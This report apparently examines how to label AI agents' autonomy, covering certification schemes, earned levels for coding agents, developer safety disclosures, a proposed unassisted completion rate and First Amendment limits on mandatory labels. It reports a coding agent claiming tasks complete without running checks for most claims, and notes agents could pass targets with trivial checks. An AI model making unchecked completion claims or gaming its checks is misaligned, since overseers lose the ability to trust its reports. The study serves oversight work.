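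This scale mixes what a system can do with what a person has to do, which Feng and colleagues try to keep separate. Researchers who have used both scales treat A.3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' Level 2, so a "Level 3" label on a product could mean two different things. Customers could also confuse it with Level 3 on the scale for driving automation.

Besides autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on their effect on the world, the complexity of their goals and the range of their tasks. An agent that recommends trades and one that executes them might get the same autonomy rating because they need equally little guidance, but the second can lose money before anyone notices.

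A customer may also allow an agent less autonomy than it can handle. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ExxonMobil that rates an agent's ability and then sets its permitted autonomy, which can be lower. The permitted level depends partly on whether people can undo the agent's mistakes. They can usually reverse a change to stored code, but not a command to a chemical plant. Because the permitted level differs between customers, a seller cannot put it on a label.

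### What an autonomy certificate would cover

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates to developers. A certificate would give the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

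1. The developer gives the issuer a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher.
2. The issuer runs its own tests.
3. If the results support the case, the issuer grants the certificate. If not, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
4. The certificate lapses when the specifications or the environment change. The developer must then apply again, though a minor update could get a faster review.

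Giving an agent a tool that edits databases would end its certificate, for example, because the agent might now need approval in new situations.

The certificate sets a maximum level of independence for the agent. This is useful to someone worried about an agent making payments without asking, but much less useful to a customer who wants to know whether the agent finishes its work correctly. A Level 4 agent could ask for approval at all the right moments and still produce bad results.

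In the proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it succeeds, then assign a level based on the help it needed. An agent that never consults its user is Level 5 by design, but it would get a lower level in this test if it failed too often alone. An issuer would have to decide whether the certificate describes the agent's design or its test result.

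### Levels that an agent has to earn

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose assigning levels to coding agents based on evidence from actual work. An agent would earn a level for one class of task at a time.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report to the user on how much work ended unchecked |
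| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a clear flag where there is none |
| L3 | Run other agents that build on each other's work | Checks behind at least 95% of completion claims, and a record of which agent produced each file version |
| L4 | Merge and release code within set policies | A signed record for each piece of work, and success on tests with known answers |

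The agent would lose a level automatically if its results got worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

Khan and Kumar K S tried their measurements on 45 sessions in which a coding agent worked for one developer. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code. It had run a check between the edit and the claim for 136 of them (42%), far below the 95% proposed for L3.

These figures come from one developer and one product, so they are weak evidence about coding agents in general. The measure counts every check that ran, even if the code failed it, which can raise the figures. But it leaves out any testing the developer did outside the agent, which can lower them. An agent could also meet the 95% target by running trivial checks, so the higher levels require tests with known answers.

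Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, base promotion on how often people correct the agent. For each skill, the correction rate must have fallen and be below a set limit, and a person must authorize the promotion. They acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is doing good work or that the reviewer has stopped looking. To check, they propose planting known errors from time to time and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

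Strict evidence requirements would probably keep many agents at low levels for now. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) sets evidence requirements for Feng and colleagues' five roles, as applied to agents that analyze satellite images in a crisis. For example, a Level 1 agent must be able to report that no suitable image exists. Nine of the twelve benchmarks reviewed in the paper never test whether an agent declines when it should, and the paper concludes that current evidence supports only Levels 1 and 2.

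### What developers disclose now

The AI Agent Index is the most detailed public survey of what developers reveal about their agents. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The sample has 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The researchers looked for 45 kinds of information about each agent, including eight about safety.

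- They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).
- Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.
- There was no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and documented outside testing for only three.
- Four agents had a system card covering the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks.

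The gap is worrying because the most independent agents were often poorly documented. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of them had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. Many developers publish tests of the underlying model instead. Staufer points out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety also depends on the agent's planning, tools and memory, which a test of the model alone can miss.

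The researchers assigned the autonomy levels themselves, using Feng and colleagues' scale. Chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at Levels 1 and 2 while a customer was designing an agent, but often at Levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running. For example, HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but a customer can set them to start automatically and work in the background without approval. A single level for the whole product would therefore be wrong for many of its users.

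Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents. A blank entry means only that they found no disclosure, and the developer may still have done testing. Only four developers sent substantive comments. The edition leaves out coding-only tools. It is also almost a year old, so developers of newer agents may disclose more or less than these figures suggest.

### The unassisted completion rate

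A customer deciding how much staff time an agent will save needs a different number from any of these levels, the unassisted completion rate:

unassisted completion rate = tasks finished correctly with no human act ÷ all tasks begun

A human act is any approval, correction, answer or takeover between the first instruction and the delivery of the result. It counts whether the person works for the customer or the seller, so Presto would have had to include its remote workers' acts.

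Suppose a company tests an invoice-processing agent on 1,000 tasks:

- 620 end with no human act.
- 250 end after a person approves or corrects a step.
- 130 end with a person taking over.

The seller could advertise that the agent completes 87% of its tasks, because it reached the end of 870 out of 1,000. But only 620 tasks, or 62%, ended without any human action. If a later check finds that 40 of those 620 results are wrong, the unassisted completion rate is 580 out of 1,000, or 58%.

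Of the 620 results that nobody touched, 40 are wrong, or about one in 16. Nothing marks these errors, so a customer who cannot tolerate that error rate has to review all 620.

The rate also has a serious flaw if a seller publishes it alone, because cautious agents score lower. Suppose that in 200 of the 250 assisted tasks, a person approved a payment and changed nothing. The developer could raise the rate from 58% to as much as 78% by removing the approval step, but the agent would then make those payments without approval. A useful label has to count approvals and corrections separately.

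The same example shows how much the result of an assisted evaluation depends on the pass mark. If the agent scored 58% in the first round, without help, it would be rated Level 5 with a pass mark of 50% but a lower level with a pass mark of 80%. Publishing the counts lets customers apply their own pass mark.

### A short label

A label for this invented agent could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
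|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 1,000 invoices, drawn at random from three customers' records |
| No human act | 620 (580 correct, 40 wrong) |
| Person approved a step without changes | 200 |
| Person corrected a step | 50 |
| Person took over | 130 |
| Human acts required | Approve every payment over $500; check finished invoices for errors |
| Who is responsible | Customer's staff approve and check; the seller answers for the test results and must announce changes |
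| Version and date | Agent 3.2, with its model version and tools; tested November 10, 2026 |

The label lists what a person must do as well as who is responsible, because some people in the British survey of car names knew that the driver was legally responsible but didn't know that the driver had to pay full attention. Customers might still misread the label, so a developer could test it on them before using it.

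The seller would probably run the test and decide which results were correct. This is less of a problem than letting a manufacturer choose the SAE level of its own vehicles, because an outsider can check the counts against the agent's logs. But few outsiders would have the logs. An independent tester could grade a random sample of the results, though a tester who depends on the seller for future work has a reason to be lenient.

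A seller can raise an agent's published success rate by testing it only on easy tasks. Suppose half the 1,000 invoices were simple and half difficult, and the agent completed 450 of the simple ones and 130 of the difficult ones correctly without human help. The overall rate is 58%, but a seller who tested only simple invoices could truthfully publish 90%. Random selection from real work prevents this if the seller fixes the sample before the test and reports every task the agent began. Even then, the sample may not resemble a new customer's invoices, so the description of the tasks is as important as the percentage.

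Most agents in the Index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the company selling an agent may not control when its model changes. If every change ended the label, as it would end one of Feng and colleagues' certificates, some agents would rarely have a valid label. The seller could instead repeat a smaller test after each change. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a 58% success rate is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 tasks. A 100-task test would therefore detect a collapse in performance but could easily miss a fall from 58% to 53%.

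An old label can also understate an agent's abilities. Claude Fable's success rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled from one version to the next, so sellers have a reason to retest products that improve.

**Cost to small developers.** If grading one invoice takes half an hour, grading 1,000 takes 500 hours, or $25,000 at $50 an hour. That is a small expense for a large company, but it might be a burden for a startup that has to retest after frequent updates. Letting small developers test 100 invoices instead would cut the cost to $2,500, and the label could show the wider margin of error. On business platforms where each customer builds a different agent, the platform could reasonably label only its standard templates.

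### Whether a US law could require the label

Sellers can adopt a label like this voluntarily. If a US legislature required it, sellers could object that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

The most lenient test for such laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. A 2025 ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, sets out the conditions:

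- The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concern the seller's own goods or services.
- The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception.
- It must not be "unjustified or unduly burdensome".

Most disclosure laws survive when a court applies the *Zauderer* test, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If a court decides that the speech is commercial but *Zauderer* does not apply, it normally uses the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting too much speech.

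Recent rulings suggest that courts accept required factual disclosures more readily than required warnings. A 2025 ruling upheld a New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The retail trade group NRF argues on appeal that even this disclosure is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial (NRF, 2026). X Corp. also lost a challenge to New York's rule that social media companies report on their content policies, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies*.

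A Texas law required food labels to warn that other countries advise against certain ingredients. The warning did not identify the ingredient or the reason. A court blocked the law and found the warning too controversial to qualify under *Zauderer*, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a critic of the law.

The closest case on AI concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quoted a ruling that the law is probably constitutional, although the judge thought *Central Hudson* was the better test. The developer xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where a brief defending the law argues for *Zauderer* (*XAI LLC v Bonta*, 2026).

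The Ninth Circuit made a relevant distinction in November 2026, in a case about California's climate disclosure rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that the court let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. But the court found that the rules on climate-related financial risk and on indirect (Scope 3) emissions were probably unconstitutional, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

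The counts, version and date on the agent label are more like a company's report of its own emissions than a forecast of financial risk, because they describe the seller's product and anyone with the records can check them. Sellers could still argue that choosing the tasks and grading the results involve judgment, so a law would be safer if it let them explain their method.

Other versions of the label would be easier to challenge. An official autonomy level would require the seller to endorse one of several competing scales. A statement that the agent is "unsafe without supervision" would be closer to the Texas warning. The line about responsibility should state only who performs each act, because who must pay for an error is a legal question the seller may dispute.

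The cost of testing is a separate problem, because a law that makes a company produce new data burdens it more than one that makes it reveal data it already has. A legislature could reduce that burden by requiring the label only from sellers who advertise that an agent works without people. The rule would resemble the one in *Zauderer*, where the state required a lawyer to disclose a fact because his own claim was misleading without it. Sellers could avoid the test by dropping the claim, but their customers would still not know how much human help the agent needs.
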